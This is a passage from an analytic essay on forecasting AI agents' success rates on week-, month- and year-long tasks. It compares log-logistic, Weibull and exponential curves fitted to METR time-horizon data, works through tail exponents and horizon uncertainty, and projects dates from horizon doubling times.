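| Own slope, all tasks | 12 h / 1 h 10 min | 0.60 | 7 h 38 min / 1 h 16 min | 0.77 |
| Own slope, private tasks | 7 h 11 min / 51 min | 0.65 | 5 h 20 min / 1 h 1 min | 0.84 |
| Shared slope, all tasks | 8 h 21 min / 1 h 36 min | 0.84 | 7 h 51 min / 1 h 30 min | 0.84 |
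| Shared slope, private tasks | 5 h 46 min / 1 h 5 min | 0.83 | 5 h 36 min / 1 h 3 min | 0.83 |

The adjustment raises the agent's own slope most or all of the way to the shared one, and barely changes the shared slope. This is some evidence that Opus 4.6's flat curve comes from bad luck and noisy human times, but it is weak because the method extrapolates into a region with no data. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the 50% horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%. Barry could not rule out a true reduction anywhere between zero and 60%.

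A cruder check also raises the exponent, but by less. Barry capped human times at 8 hours, reasoning that extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Recent agents' 50% horizons fell by 10–15% and their 80% horizons by less. Even if the 80% horizon had not moved, that drop in the 50% horizon would raise Opus 4.6's exponent only to about 0.63.

Errors that all run in the same direction have a different effect. If every human time were too long by a factor of two, both horizons would be too long by a factor of two and β would not change. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons. Random uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either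 direction. That is a serious problem for anyone who needs to know h, but it does not change the exponent if the error is the same factor for short and long tasks.

The true tail exponent may differ from the fitted one if the error in METR's human times varies with task length. If the times are right for one-minute tasks but twice the true length for 30-hour ones, the true exponent is about 10% higher than the fitted one. If the times for the long tasks are half the true length, it is about 8% lower. There are two reasons to suspect that METR's times for long tasks are too short. They leave out failed human attempts, which are more common on long tasks, and the people who attempted the hardest tasks may have been more skilled than the rest. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

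### A range for β

A tail exponent of 0.6 to 1.0 is defensible for current agents, and about 0.85 is the best single figure. The bottom of the range is Opus 4.6's slope with no adjustment for failures on easy tasks or random errors in human times, both of which make a slope too shallow. The top is roughly Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope, and roughly what Opus 4.6's would be if it never failed a task under 15 minutes. Values slightly above 1 aren't absurd, given the flat stretch in the middle of the suite, but no published pair of horizons here gives a value meaningfully above 1.

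If METR's 80% horizons were far too long, the exponent would be well below 0.6. Jonas Moss (2026) argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that they are too long by roughly a factor of ten. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. According to Moss, METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty, but hard tasks lower average success more than easy ones raise it. Dividing Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by ten and leaving its 50% horizon unchanged would give β = 0.3.

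METR fits its curve to the pooled results of easy and hard tasks, so the average already includes the variation in difficulty. Barry also tried a local regression, which estimates success at each length from the tasks nearest to it and doesn't assume a logistic shape. It put Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 1 hour 7 minutes, almost the same as the logistic fit. If the agent's average success had dropped to 80% by 7 minutes, the local regression would not have given that result.

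The horizon should come from the same fit as the exponent. For Opus 4.6, an exponent of 0.60 goes with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and an exponent of 0.84 goes with a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. Combining the 0.84 exponent with the 12-hour horizon would overstate success at every task length.

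## Calculating success on week- and month-long tasks

To predict an agent's success rate on a long task, the log-logistic curve needs the task's human time t, the agent's 50% horizon h and the tail exponent β. Suppose h is 12 hours, about the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and β is 0.8. The calculation for a 40-hour work week has three steps:

1. Divide the task length by the horizon: 40/12 = 3.33.
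2. Raise the result to the power β: 3.33^0.8 = 2.62. These are the odds against success, so the agent fails 2.62 times for each success.
3. Add 1 and take the reciprocal: 1/3.62 = 0.276, or 28%.

The exponential curve uses the same ratio of task length to horizon. It gives 2^(−3.33), or 9.9%.

For a 167-hour work month, the ratio is 13.9. Raising it to the power 0.8 gives 8.22, so the log-logistic success rate is 1/(1 + 8.22), or 11%. The exponential curve gives 2^(−13.9), which is 0.0065%, or one success in about 15,500 attempts.

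| Curve (h = 12 hours) | Work week | Multiple of exponential | Work month | Multiple of exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 33% | 3.3 | 17% | 2,600 |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 28% | 2.8 | 11% | 1,700 |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 23% | 2.3 | 6.7% | 1,000 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 24% | 2.4 | 3.5% | 530 |
| Exponential | 9.9% | 1 | 0.0065% | 1 |

For a week-long task, the two main curves differ by a factor of two or three, which is no worse than many other errors in such a forecast. For a month-long task, they differ by a factor of at least 1,000. The exact value of β matters far less than the choice of curve. Raising β from 0.6 to 1 lowers the log-logistic curve's predicted success rate on a month-long task by a factor of 2.5, and even β = 1.1, the rough upper bound for the steeper part of METR's data, gives 5.2%. To match the exponential curve's prediction for a month-long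 task, the log-logistic curve would need a β of about 3.7.

The logistic and exponential curves diverge mostly after the first week. With β = 0.8, the logistic gives success rates of 28% at one week, 18% at two, 14% at three and 11% at four. The second figure is 65% of the first, the third is 76% of the second, and the fourth is 82% of the third. On the exponential curve, each week's figure is only 9.9% of the previous one. Under the prefix assumption, these ratios can be read as survival within a single project. An agent that usually fails at a week's work would then, having completed three weeks, get through the fourth 82% of the time. That is hard to believe unless the projects that get that far are mostly the easier ones.

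### Tails between the two curves

The Weibull curve in the table is S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k). At k = 1 it reduces to the exponential curve. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task gets longer, but more slowly than on the log-logistic curve, so success eventually drops faster than any power of task length. Gus Hamilton had looked into fitting the Weibull curve to METR's data, and Barry included it among the alternatives to METR's standard logistic fit. The Weibull fit predicted results on task families left out of the fitting about as well as the logistic fit.

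A k of 0.6 is realistic for Opus 4.6. On a Weibull curve, (h80/h50)^k equals 0.322, so the two horizons determine k just as they determine β. Barry's Weibull horizons imply a k of about 0.5 before he adjusts for errors in human times and about 0.66 afterwards.

METR's published horizons do not determine the tail of the success curve. A log-logistic curve with β = 0.6 and a Weibull curve with k = 0.49 both pass through 80% at 70 minutes and 50% at 12 hours. At a week, the log-logistic curve gives 33% and the Weibull curve 29%, a difference too small for any realistic number of tests to detect. The corresponding figures are 17% and 8% at a month, and 4.4% and 0.02% at a work year of 2,000 hours.

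Barry also tried a Cauchy curve, which has a heavier tail than the log-logistic. Its success rate on very long tasks falls only as the reciprocal of the logarithm of t/h. A Cauchy curve drawn through the same two horizons gives 18% success on month-long tasks and 10% on year-long ones. There is less reason to take this curve seriously, because Barry's list of curves that predicted about as well as the standard fit includes the Weibull but not the Cauchy.

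### Figures for Claude Opus 4.6

The main table holds h at 12 hours in order to isolate the effect of the curve. For Opus 4.6 itself, only the row with β = 0.6 uses a horizon and a slope from the same fit. Other fits to the same agent's results have steeper slopes and shorter horizons, and both changes lower the forecast:

| Fit for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Slope | Work week | Work month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
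| Logistic, own slope | 12 h | β = 0.60 | 33% | 17% |
| Logistic, own slope, noise-adjusted | 7 h 38 min | β = 0.77 | 22% | 8.5% |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8 h 21 min | β = 0.84 | 21% | 7.5% |
| Logistic, shared slope, private tasks, noise-adjusted | 5 h 36 min | β = 0.83 | 16% | 5.6% |
| Weibull | about 11 h 10 min | k = 0.50 | 27% | 7% |
| Weibull, noise-adjusted | 6 h 49 min | k = 0.66 | 11% | 0.3% |

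The best single estimates are probably 21% for a week and 7.5% for a month, because the fit with a shared slope best predicted results on omitted tasks. But all of those tasks were under 30 hours, so the comparison is weak evidence about which curve to trust at 167 hours. The noise-adjusted Weibull fit is a reasonable analysis of the same data, and its forecast for a month is 25 times lower.

### A 40-hour horizon

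Newer agents have much longer horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal gives no success rate, but METR's headline measure is the 50% horizon, so the natural reading is h = 40 hours.

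Every curve is then defined to give a 50% chance of success on a week-long task. The slopes in the next table come from earlier agents, so the log-logistic rows show a plausible range, not a fit to GPT-6 Astra's own results.

| Curve (h = 40 hours) | Work month (167 hours) | Work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | 30% | 8.7% |
| Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 24% | 4.2% |
| Log-logistic, β = 1 | 19% | 2.0% |
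| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 20% | 0.07% |
| Exponential | 5.5% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

For a month-long task, the choice of curve now changes the forecast by a factor of 3.5 to 5.5. That still matters to someone deciding whether to delegate a project, but one curve no longer gives a fair chance of success where the other gives almost none. Disagreement that extreme now appears for tasks that take a work year, where the log-logistic curve with β = 0.6 gives about 9% and the exponential curve gives about one in 10¹⁵.

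### Only the ratio to the horizon matters

Neither formula contains t except in the ratio t/h. Writing x for that ratio, the log-logistic success rate divided by the exponential one is

2^x / (1 + x^β)

How much the curves disagree on a month-long task therefore depends on the agent's horizon. They disagree widely for an agent with a 12-hour horizon, for which x is 13.9. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, x is 4.2, and the curves disagree about as much as they do for the 12-hour agent on a week-long task, where x is 3.3.

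With β = 0.8, the gap reaches each power of ten at these lengths:

| Log-logistic success exceeds exponential by | Task length in horizons | Length if h = 12 hours | Length if h = 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.6 | 68 hours | 226 hours |
| 100 times | 9.5 | 114 hours | 378 hours |
| 1,000 times | 13.1 | 157 hours | 524 hours |

Each further tenfold increase in the gap requires adding fewer than four horizons to the task length. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the gap reaches a factor of 1,000 on tasks a little over three work months long.

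The rule also applies to old data. A 14-hour task is about as long relative to a one-hour horizon as a month-long task is relative to a 12-hour horizon. If the curve has kept the same shape as agents improved, the results of weak agents on day-long tasks are evidence about strong agents on month-long tasks. That assumption could be wrong, because a month-long project differs from a 14-hour task in more than its length.

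### Matching the curves at 80%

Both curves in these comparisons pass through the 50% horizon. This choice makes a very large difference for the exponential curve, because that curve has only one adjustable number and can pass through both of an agent's published horizons only if they happen to have the right ratio.

Opus 4.6's horizons don't fit Ord's constant hazard rate. With a half-life of 12 hours, a constant rate would put the 80% horizon at 3 hours 52 minutes, but the measured one is about 70 minutes. An exponential curve drawn through that measured point instead has a half-life of 70/0.322 = 217 minutes, or 3.6 hours. A work week is 11 of these half-lives, so the predicted success rate is near 0.05%, about 200 times lower than the 9.9% from the curve matched at the 50% horizon. The predicted chance of completing a month-long task drops from one in 15,500 to roughly one in 10¹⁴.

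Matching at 80% instead of 50% has little effect on a power law. If β is fixed at 1, a log-logistic curve through 80% at 70 minutes has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 40 minutes. It predicts 10% success on week-long tasks and 2.7% on month-long tasks, compared with 23% and 6.7% when matched at 50%.

Matching at 50% gives a fairer test of the exponential curve on long tasks. In Cotra's count, METR's suite had 19 software tasks with estimated human times above 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. An exponential curve with a half-life of 3.6 hours gives at most 22% on tasks that long. The four tasks solved reliably are already 21% of the 19, and the agent's successes on the other ten add to that. That curve is therefore too low just beyond 8 hours, which makes it a poor test of how badly a constant hazard rate does at a month.

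A single exponential fitted to all of the agent's results would probably have a half-life between 3.6 and 12 hours, which gives a success rate between 0.05% and 9.9% on week-long tasks. A claim that the two curves differ by some large factor therefore means little unless it also states the point at which they agree.

### Uncertainty in the horizon

An error in h can matter more than the choice of curve. Opus 4.6's 95% confidence interval for h runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newer 40-hour figure may be no more certain, since Faisal notes that most human times in METR's new suite are estimates. Barry estimates that the choice of tasks often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 20 to 80 hours.

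| 50% horizon | Work month, log-logistic (β = 0.8) | Work month, exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 6.0% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 12 hours | 11% | 0.0065% |
| 20 hours | 15% | 0.31% |
| 40 hours | 24% | 5.5% |
| 55 hours | 29% | 12% |
| 66 hours | 32% | 17% |
| 80 hours | 36% | 24% |

An exponential curve with a 55-hour horizon gives a 12% chance of success on a month-long task, slightly more than a log-logistic curve with a 12-hour horizon. Both horizons are inside Opus 4.6's interval. If the agent completed about one in nine month-long tasks, we couldn't tell from that alone which tail was right. Week-long tasks would be more informative, because the 55-hour exponential gives 60% on them and the 12-hour log-logistic gives 28%.

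The two columns respond so differently to changes in the horizon because their local exponents differ. For a month-long task and a 12-hour horizon, making the horizon 1% longer raises the exponential success rate by 9.6% and the log-logistic one by 0.7%. Forecasting success on a month-long task with the exponential curve therefore requires a very accurate horizon, while a power-law forecast is still usable if the horizon is wrong by a factor of two.

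A forecaster who is sure that the hazard rate is constant, but unsure of the horizon h, should not report a 0.0065% chance of success on a month-long task. Suppose this forecaster gives a 90% chance to a horizon of 12 hours and a 10% chance to 55 hours. The chance of success is then 0.9 × 0.0065% + 0.1 × 12%, or about 1.2%, nearly 200 times the figure for 12 hours alone. Almost all of that 1.2% comes from the possibility that the agent is much better than it seems. The same uncertainty raises the log-logistic forecast only from 11% to 13%. Once forecasts account for uncertainty about h, the two curves therefore give closer results than the main table suggests.

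The table fixes β at 0.8, which slightly understates the uncertainty in the log-logistic forecasts because, in a real fit, a longer 50% horizon tends to go with a flatter slope. If Opus 4.6's 80% horizon stayed at 70 minutes while its 50% horizon moved across the interval, predicted success on month-long tasks would range from 4% to 42%.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work, and this variation may be larger than the statistical error. In March 2026 Cotra pointed to agents that had written a C compiler and ported a large game, projects that would take a person weeks or months. She judged that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks. At h = 100 hours, the log-logistic curve with β = 0.8 predicts a 40% success rate on a month-long task and the exponential curve predicts 31%, so the choice of curve hardly matters.

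Everyday work seems to be at the other extreme. According to Faisal, the author and investor Ramez Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate 80% horizons on real-world tasks. The estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. With β = 0.8, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half and a 2.3% chance of success on a month-long task. Under the exponential curve, that chance is effectively zero. Forecasters should therefore start with the horizon for the kind of work a project involves, if anyone has measured it, before considering the tail.

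### Which hours to count

The last input is the task length, and the most common mistake is probably to enter calendar time. A calendar week has 168 hours, almost exactly the number in a work month, so entering 168 for a week-long task gives the answer for a month-long one. For the agent with a 12-hour horizon, this mistake lowers the estimated success rate from 28% to 11% on the log-logistic curve with β = 0.8, and from one in ten to about one in 16,000 on the exponential curve. Entering a full calendar month, about 730 hours, gives 3.6% on the log-logistic curve instead of the correct 11%.

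Using the agent's own running time as the task length is also wrong. An agent working at four times human speed would finish a work month in about 42 hours, but the task length in the formula should still be 167 hours. An agent that runs for a month has not necessarily done a month-long task, because it may have done many short ones or spent the time stuck.

A task's length also depends on who does it. METR says a two-hour task in its suite is best understood as one that someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelancer, could complete in two hours. Companies usually estimate projects by how long their own experienced staff would take. If a job takes an insider a month (167 hours) and would take a capable newcomer two, the task length to use in the forecast is 334 hours. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, this correction lowers the log-logistic forecast with β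 = 0.8 from 24% to 15%, and the exponential one from 5.5% to 0.31%. Doubling the task length has the same effect as halving the horizon.

Projects with several workers need a similar conversion. Five people working for a month put in 835 hours. With h = 40 hours and β = 0.8, the forecast for a task of that length is 8%, compared with 24% for one person's month, and the exponential curve gives about one in two million. Cotra mentions a colleague's proposal to measure difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, on the grounds that long projects split up more easily than short ones. That might be a better measure, but it would need its own horizons and slopes, because a team's calendar time can't be used in a curve fitted to the hours of people working alone.

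## Forecasting when month-long tasks become reliable

A month-long task stays 167 hours long while agents' horizons grow, so its success rate rises over time even if the shape of the success curve never changes. Suppose the 50% horizon is h₀ today and doubles every D months. After m months it is h₀ · 2^(m/D), and the log-logistic curve becomes

log odds = β · log(h₀/t) + (β · log 2 / D) · m

For a fixed task length t, the log odds of success rise linearly with calendar time, so the success rate follows a logistic curve and the odds double every D/β months. The rise is gradual, and going from 1% to 50% takes as long as going from 50% to 99%.

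On the exponential curve, each doubling of the horizon replaces the success rate with its square root. An agent that starts with a one-in-a-million success rate goes to 0.1%, then 3%, 18%, 42%, 65% and 81%. Its success rate would stay near zero for years, and then most of the rise would happen in four doublings, from 3% to 81%.

### From a 40-hour horizon

Take h₀ = 40 hours, the horizon used above for the newest agents, and D = 3.6 months, the doubling time from METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Success on month-long tasks is then:

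| Date | 50% horizon | Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 4 hours | 10% | 5% | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| May 2026 | 13 hours | 18% | 11% | 0.01% |
| November 2026 | 40 hours | 30% | 24% | 5.5% |
| May 2027 | 127 hours | 46% | 45% | 40% |
| November 2027 | 403 hours | 63% | 67% | 75% |
| November 2028 | 4,060 hours | 87% | 93% | 97% |
| November 2029 | 41,000 hours | 96% | 98.8% | 99.7% |

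The forecast date for a given success rate depends on how many times the 50% horizon must double to reach the required length. An 80% success rate means odds of 4. On the logistic curve with β = 0.6, the 50% horizon must be 4^(1/0.6), or 10.1, times the task length. For a month-long task, that is about 1,680 hours, which is 5.4 doublings away. On the exponential curve, the 80% horizon is 0.322 times the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 519 hours is enough, which is 3.7 doublings away.

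| Success on month-long tasks | Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 doublings, 7 months | 2.1 doublings, 7 months | 2.1 doublings, 7 months |
| 80% | 5.4 doublings, 19 months | 4.6 doublings, 16 months | 3.7 doublings, 13 months |
| 90% | 7.3 doublings, 26 months | 6.0 doublings, 22 months | 4.8 doublings, 17 months |
| 99% | 13.1 doublings, 47 months | 10.3 doublings, 37 months | 8.2 doublings, 29 months |

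If we count from 20 November 2026, every curve reaches 50% success in July 2027. The curves reach 80% between about New Year 2028 and July 2028, and 99% between May 2029 and October 2030.

### Checking the two inputs

The doubling time of 3.6 months is plausible but short by historical standards. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days (4.4 months) in 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth of about ten times a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months.

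A cruder check compares individual agents. In December 2025, METR published a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Going from 5 hours to 40 is three doublings in 11 months, or 3.7 months each. Starting from the 12 hours published for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 gives 1.7 doublings in nine months, or 5.2 months each. Using the shared-slope horizon of 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 gives 4.0 months per doubling. These comparisons also mix task suites, so they do little more than rule out the old seven-month pace for this period.

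| Doubling time | 50% | 80%, β = 0.6 | 80%, exponential | 99%, β = 0.6 | 99%, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 7 months | 19 months | 13 months | 47 months | 29 months |
| 4.4 months | 9 months | 24 months | 16 months | 58 months | 36 months |
| 7 months | 14 months | 38 months | 26 months | 92 months | 57 months |

The 40-hour horizon is less certain than the doubling time, but errors in it affect distant forecasts less. ErnestScribbler found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which would shift every date by about four months. That is more than half the wait for 50% success but less than a tenth of the wait for 99% at β = 0.6. An error in the doubling time accumulates with each doubling. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of ErnestScribbler's analysis, though they might change more if stronger people attempted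 the harder tasks.

### Why the order of the curves reverses

In November 2026, the log-logistic curve with β = 0.6 gives month-long tasks more than five times the success rate that the exponential curve does. The log-logistic curve passes 10% around November 2025, and the exponential curve does so around the end of 2026. But the log-logistic curve reaches 99% a year and a half later than the exponential curve.

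The log-logistic curve gives a higher success rate than the other curve only for tasks longer than the 50% horizon. A month-long task is at first longer than the horizon, but once the horizon passes 167 hours, the log-logistic curve gives the lower success rate for that task. Its weak dependence on task length makes early successes less rare, but also means that a longer horizon does less to remove the remaining failures.

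When failures are rare, the failure rate falls more slowly on the log-logistic curve than on the exponential curve as the horizon grows. The exponential curve makes the failure rate proportional to t/h, so doubling the horizon halves it. The log-logistic curve makes it proportional to (t/h)^β, so with β = 0.6, halving it takes 1.7 doublings. Cutting the failure rate tenfold, for example from 1% to 0.1%, takes 12 months on the exponential curve and 20 months on the log-logistic curve.

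The delay comes from how often agents fail at tasks far below their horizon, not from the tail itself. The Weibull curve with k = 0.6 eventually falls faster than any power of task length, yet it reaches 80% after 17 months and 99% after 44, close to the log-logistic dates for β = 0.6. A low fitted β may partly reflect misread instructions and faulty scoring on easy tasks. If such failures persist, they also cap the success rate. With the failure rate of 1 in 200 that Barry built into one of his fits, success at β = 0.6 reaches 99% about six months later and never reaches 99.9%.

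The 99% dates also require 50% horizons that are hard to interpret and are best read as values that satisfy the formula. At β = 0.6, an agent that completes 99% of month-long tasks has a 50% horizon of about 354,000 hours, or 177 work years. At β = 0.8 the horizon is 26 work years, and on the exponential curve it is just under six. METR says that even for a three-year horizon there is no right answer about what the agent could do, for instance how much feedback it would need from a manager.

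### Waiting for each level of reliability

The wait between two reliability levels depends only on the doubling time and the ratio between the two horizons, not on the length of the task. In 2025 Ord used this to estimate how long after an agent's 50% horizon its 80%, 90%, 99% and 99.9% horizons would reach a given length. Assuming a constant hazard rate and a seven-month doubling time, the rounded answers were one, two, four and six years, with two more years for each additional nine of reliability. The table gives the unrounded waits for that doubling time and for the newer one.

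| Wait after the 50% horizon | Constant hazard, D = 7 months | Constant hazard, D = 3.6 months | β = 0.8, D = 3.6 months | β = 0.6, D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 90% | 19 months | 10 months | 14 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 43 months | 22 months | 30 months | 40 months |
| 99.9% | 66 months | 34 months | 45 months | 60 months |

Faster growth has roughly halved the waits under a constant hazard rate. But the waits in the β = 0.6 column are almost the same as Ord's 2025 waits, because the flatter curve requires extra doublings, which take about as much time as the faster growth saves. Ord's waits could therefore still be nearly right, even if the constant hazard rate he assumed is wrong.

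Pranay Mahendrakar made the general argument in an October 2026 preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*, which Zhao summarises. The preprint compares a constant hazard rate, a model in which the agent's steps get less reliable, and the log-logistic curve. Mahendrakar argues that these describe different levels of the same data, and that which one is right barely affects the 50% trend but does affect every high-reliability forecast.

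Replacing the logistic fit with a Weibull one lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to about 11 hours 10 minutes. That difference is a tenth of a doubling, or 11 days at the current pace. A single exponential curve could lower the horizon much further, but if it lowered every agent's horizon by a similar factor, the trend would start lower and the doubling time would stay the same.

METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to grow much as the 50% and 80% horizons have. Any of these curves could be consistent with that growth, so it doesn't establish how large the gap is between the 50% and 99% horizons. Measuring that gap directly would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and METR notes that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

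Starting from a measured 80% horizon avoids most of the dependence on the curve when forecasting 80% success. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes in February 2026, which is 7.2 doublings short of a work month. At 3.6 months per doubling, it reaches a work month in April 2028. The 40-hour horizon with β = 0.8 gives the same date, about three months after the exponential date. The agreement is partly luck, given the uncertainty in both horizons, but starting from a measured horizon is still the better method whenever one is available at the reliability a project needs.

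### What would break the forecast

All of these dates assume a constant β. The similar growth of the 50% and 80% horizons supports this assumption, with doubling times of 212 and 213 days in METR's original data. If newer agents had flatter curves, the 80% horizon would grow more slowly than the 50% horizon. For example, if β fell from 0.8 to 0.6 over a year in which the 50% horizon grew tenfold, the 80% horizon would double every 4.8 months, compared with every 3.6 months if β stayed constant. If β rose, the 80% horizon would grow faster than the 50% horizon, and the high-reliability dates would be earlier.

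A steady doubling time is a stronger assumption. In January 2026 Cotra noted that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. To allow for faster growth, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The horizon reached 40 hours in November. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's note on the limits of the method gives a reason to expect growth to speed up eventually, since an AI as generally capable as people would arguably have an infinite horizon.

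Small changes in doubling time mainly affect the distant dates. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, month-long tasks would reach 50% success less than two weeks earlier, but at β = 0.6 they would reach 99% in 27 months instead of 47. The gap at 99% between the β = 0.6 curve and the exponential would shrink from 18 months to 6. If each doubling took 10% longer than the one before, the 99% date at β = 0.6 would be more than seven years away.

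A slowdown would take time to detect. After six months, the horizon would be 127 hours with a 3.6-month doubling time and 72 hours with a seven-month one, a difference within the usual factor-of-two uncertainty. After a year, the figures would be 403 and 131 hours, which should be distinguishable if the suite has enough tasks of that length. Some doublings may also be harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may explain part of any speed-up in 2024, because the leading horizon rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in 2023 to about an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. It explains little of the growth since then, which was all above 30 minutes, but there may be similar easy or hard stretches at longer task lengths.

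The assumption about the task mix is probably the most likely to fail. METR (2026) found the trend somewhat sensitive to task composition when it introduced TH1.1. If the mix changes, the same agent's horizon would jump between the old and new tasks, so comparisons across suites need at least a few agents tested on both. Work outside the suite may follow a different trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that for matched models, benchmark-based 80% horizons were 33 times those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those on Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

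A work month is nine to ten doublings away from internal 80% horizons of 9 to 16 minutes. That would take about three years at METR's pace and longer at the slower pace Naam describes. Some of the tasks people hand over may be impossible, as Naam acknowledges, so part of the gap may not reflect agents' abilities. If one in five were impossible, no agent could succeed on more than 80% of them. But a company planning around its own projects should give more weight to a horizon measured on such work than to the dates in the tables above, which apply to self-contained tasks that a program can score.

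## What a low success rate on long tasks means

Using its own fitted slope, Claude Opus 4.6 has a predicted success rate of 17% on month-long tasks. The agent might reliably complete about one in six of these tasks and always fail the rest, or it might have a one-in-six chance of completing each one. The success curve is an average over tasks, so it looks the same in both cases.

The average also doesn't show how failures arise within a task. The log-logistic curve with β at or below 1 has a hazard rate that falls as tasks get longer, but a mix of tasks with different constant hazard rates can produce exactly the same curve.

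### Constant rates with a power-law average

Suppose every task has a constant hazard rate λ, so that the agent completes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt), but λ differs from task to task. Suppose also that tasks of every length have the same mix of rates, and that the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. Low rates are then more common than high ones, and the share of tasks with rates in a narrow band dλ is h · e^(−hλ) dλ. The success curve is the average of e^(−λt) over this mix:

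S(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · h · e^(−hλ) dλ = h · ∫₀^∞ e^(−(h+t)λ) dλ = h/(h + t)

Dividing the numerator and denominator by h gives 1/(1 + t/h), the log-logistic curve with β = 1. The success rate on each kind of task falls exponentially, but the average across kinds has a power-law tail.

The integral also explains why the hazard rate falls. Under the prefix assumption, attempts at tasks with high failure rates have mostly failed by time t, so those still on track are mostly at tasks with low failure rates. The average rate among the remaining attempts is 1/(h + t), which is the curve's hazard rate. This average falls as t grows, even though each task's failure rate stays the same.

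On long tasks, the success rate depends almost entirely on how many tasks have failure rates near zero. The AI almost always fails a task of length t if the task's failure rate is far above 1/t, and almost always succeeds if it is far below. For a 12-hour horizon and a month-long task, 6.9% of tasks have failure rates below 1/t, close to the 6.7% success rate the curve gives. Doubling the task length halves this cutoff, which leaves about half as many tasks below it. With β = 0.6, halving the cutoff would leave about 66% as many, so a flatter tail means more tasks have extremely low failure rates.

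The power-law tail may not hold for very long tasks, because it requires some tasks to have extremely low failure rates. To succeed 90% of the time at a month-long task, an agent can fail only about once per 1,600 human-hours. If every task had a rate of at least one failure per 1,000 hours, success would eventually fall exponentially, but tests on tasks of up to 30 hours would hardly reveal it. At that rate, an agent would fail a 30-hour task only 3% of the time, and six or eight attempts are too few to distinguish that from never failing.

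### Three kinds of task

A realistic curve doesn't need a continuous range of rates. Suppose a third of tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, a third have a half-life of 12 hours, and a third are easy, with a half-life of 180 hours. The average then follows the log-logistic curve with β = 0.6 and a 12-hour horizon very closely up to a month:

| Human time | Hard | Middle | Easy | Average | Log-logistic |
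|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 81% | 82% |
| 12 hours | 0.02% | 50% | 95% | 49% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 0% | 10% | 86% | 32% | 33% |
| 167 hours | 0% | 0.006% | 53% | 18% | 17% |
| 2,000 hours | 0% | 0% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 4.4% |

Nearly all the successes on month-long tasks come from the easy third. On tasks that take a work year, the AI fails even the easy ones, and the average success rate drops far below the log-logistic curve. Matching the power law there would require a fourth kind of task with a half-life of thousands of hours.

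### How little the curve constrains single tasks

Zhao (November 2026) proves that every log-logistic curve with β at or below 1 is a mixture of constant hazard rates. The proof uses Bernstein's theorem, under which a function is an average of decaying exponentials exactly when it is completely monotone, meaning that it is positive and falling and its successive derivatives alternate in sign. The log-logistic curve has this property when β is at or below 1. When β is above 1, its hazard rate rises at first, which can't happen in a mixture of constant rates because the riskiest tasks drop out soonest.

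Weibull curves with k at or below 1 can also be written as mixtures of constant-hazard curves. In February 2026, Ord concluded from Gus Hamilton's Weibull fits that agents' hazard rates decline during a task, and found it convincing that k was below 1 for every agent. But those agents attempted largely the same tasks, so a spread in difficulty would lower k for all of them, even if the hazard rate were constant within each task.

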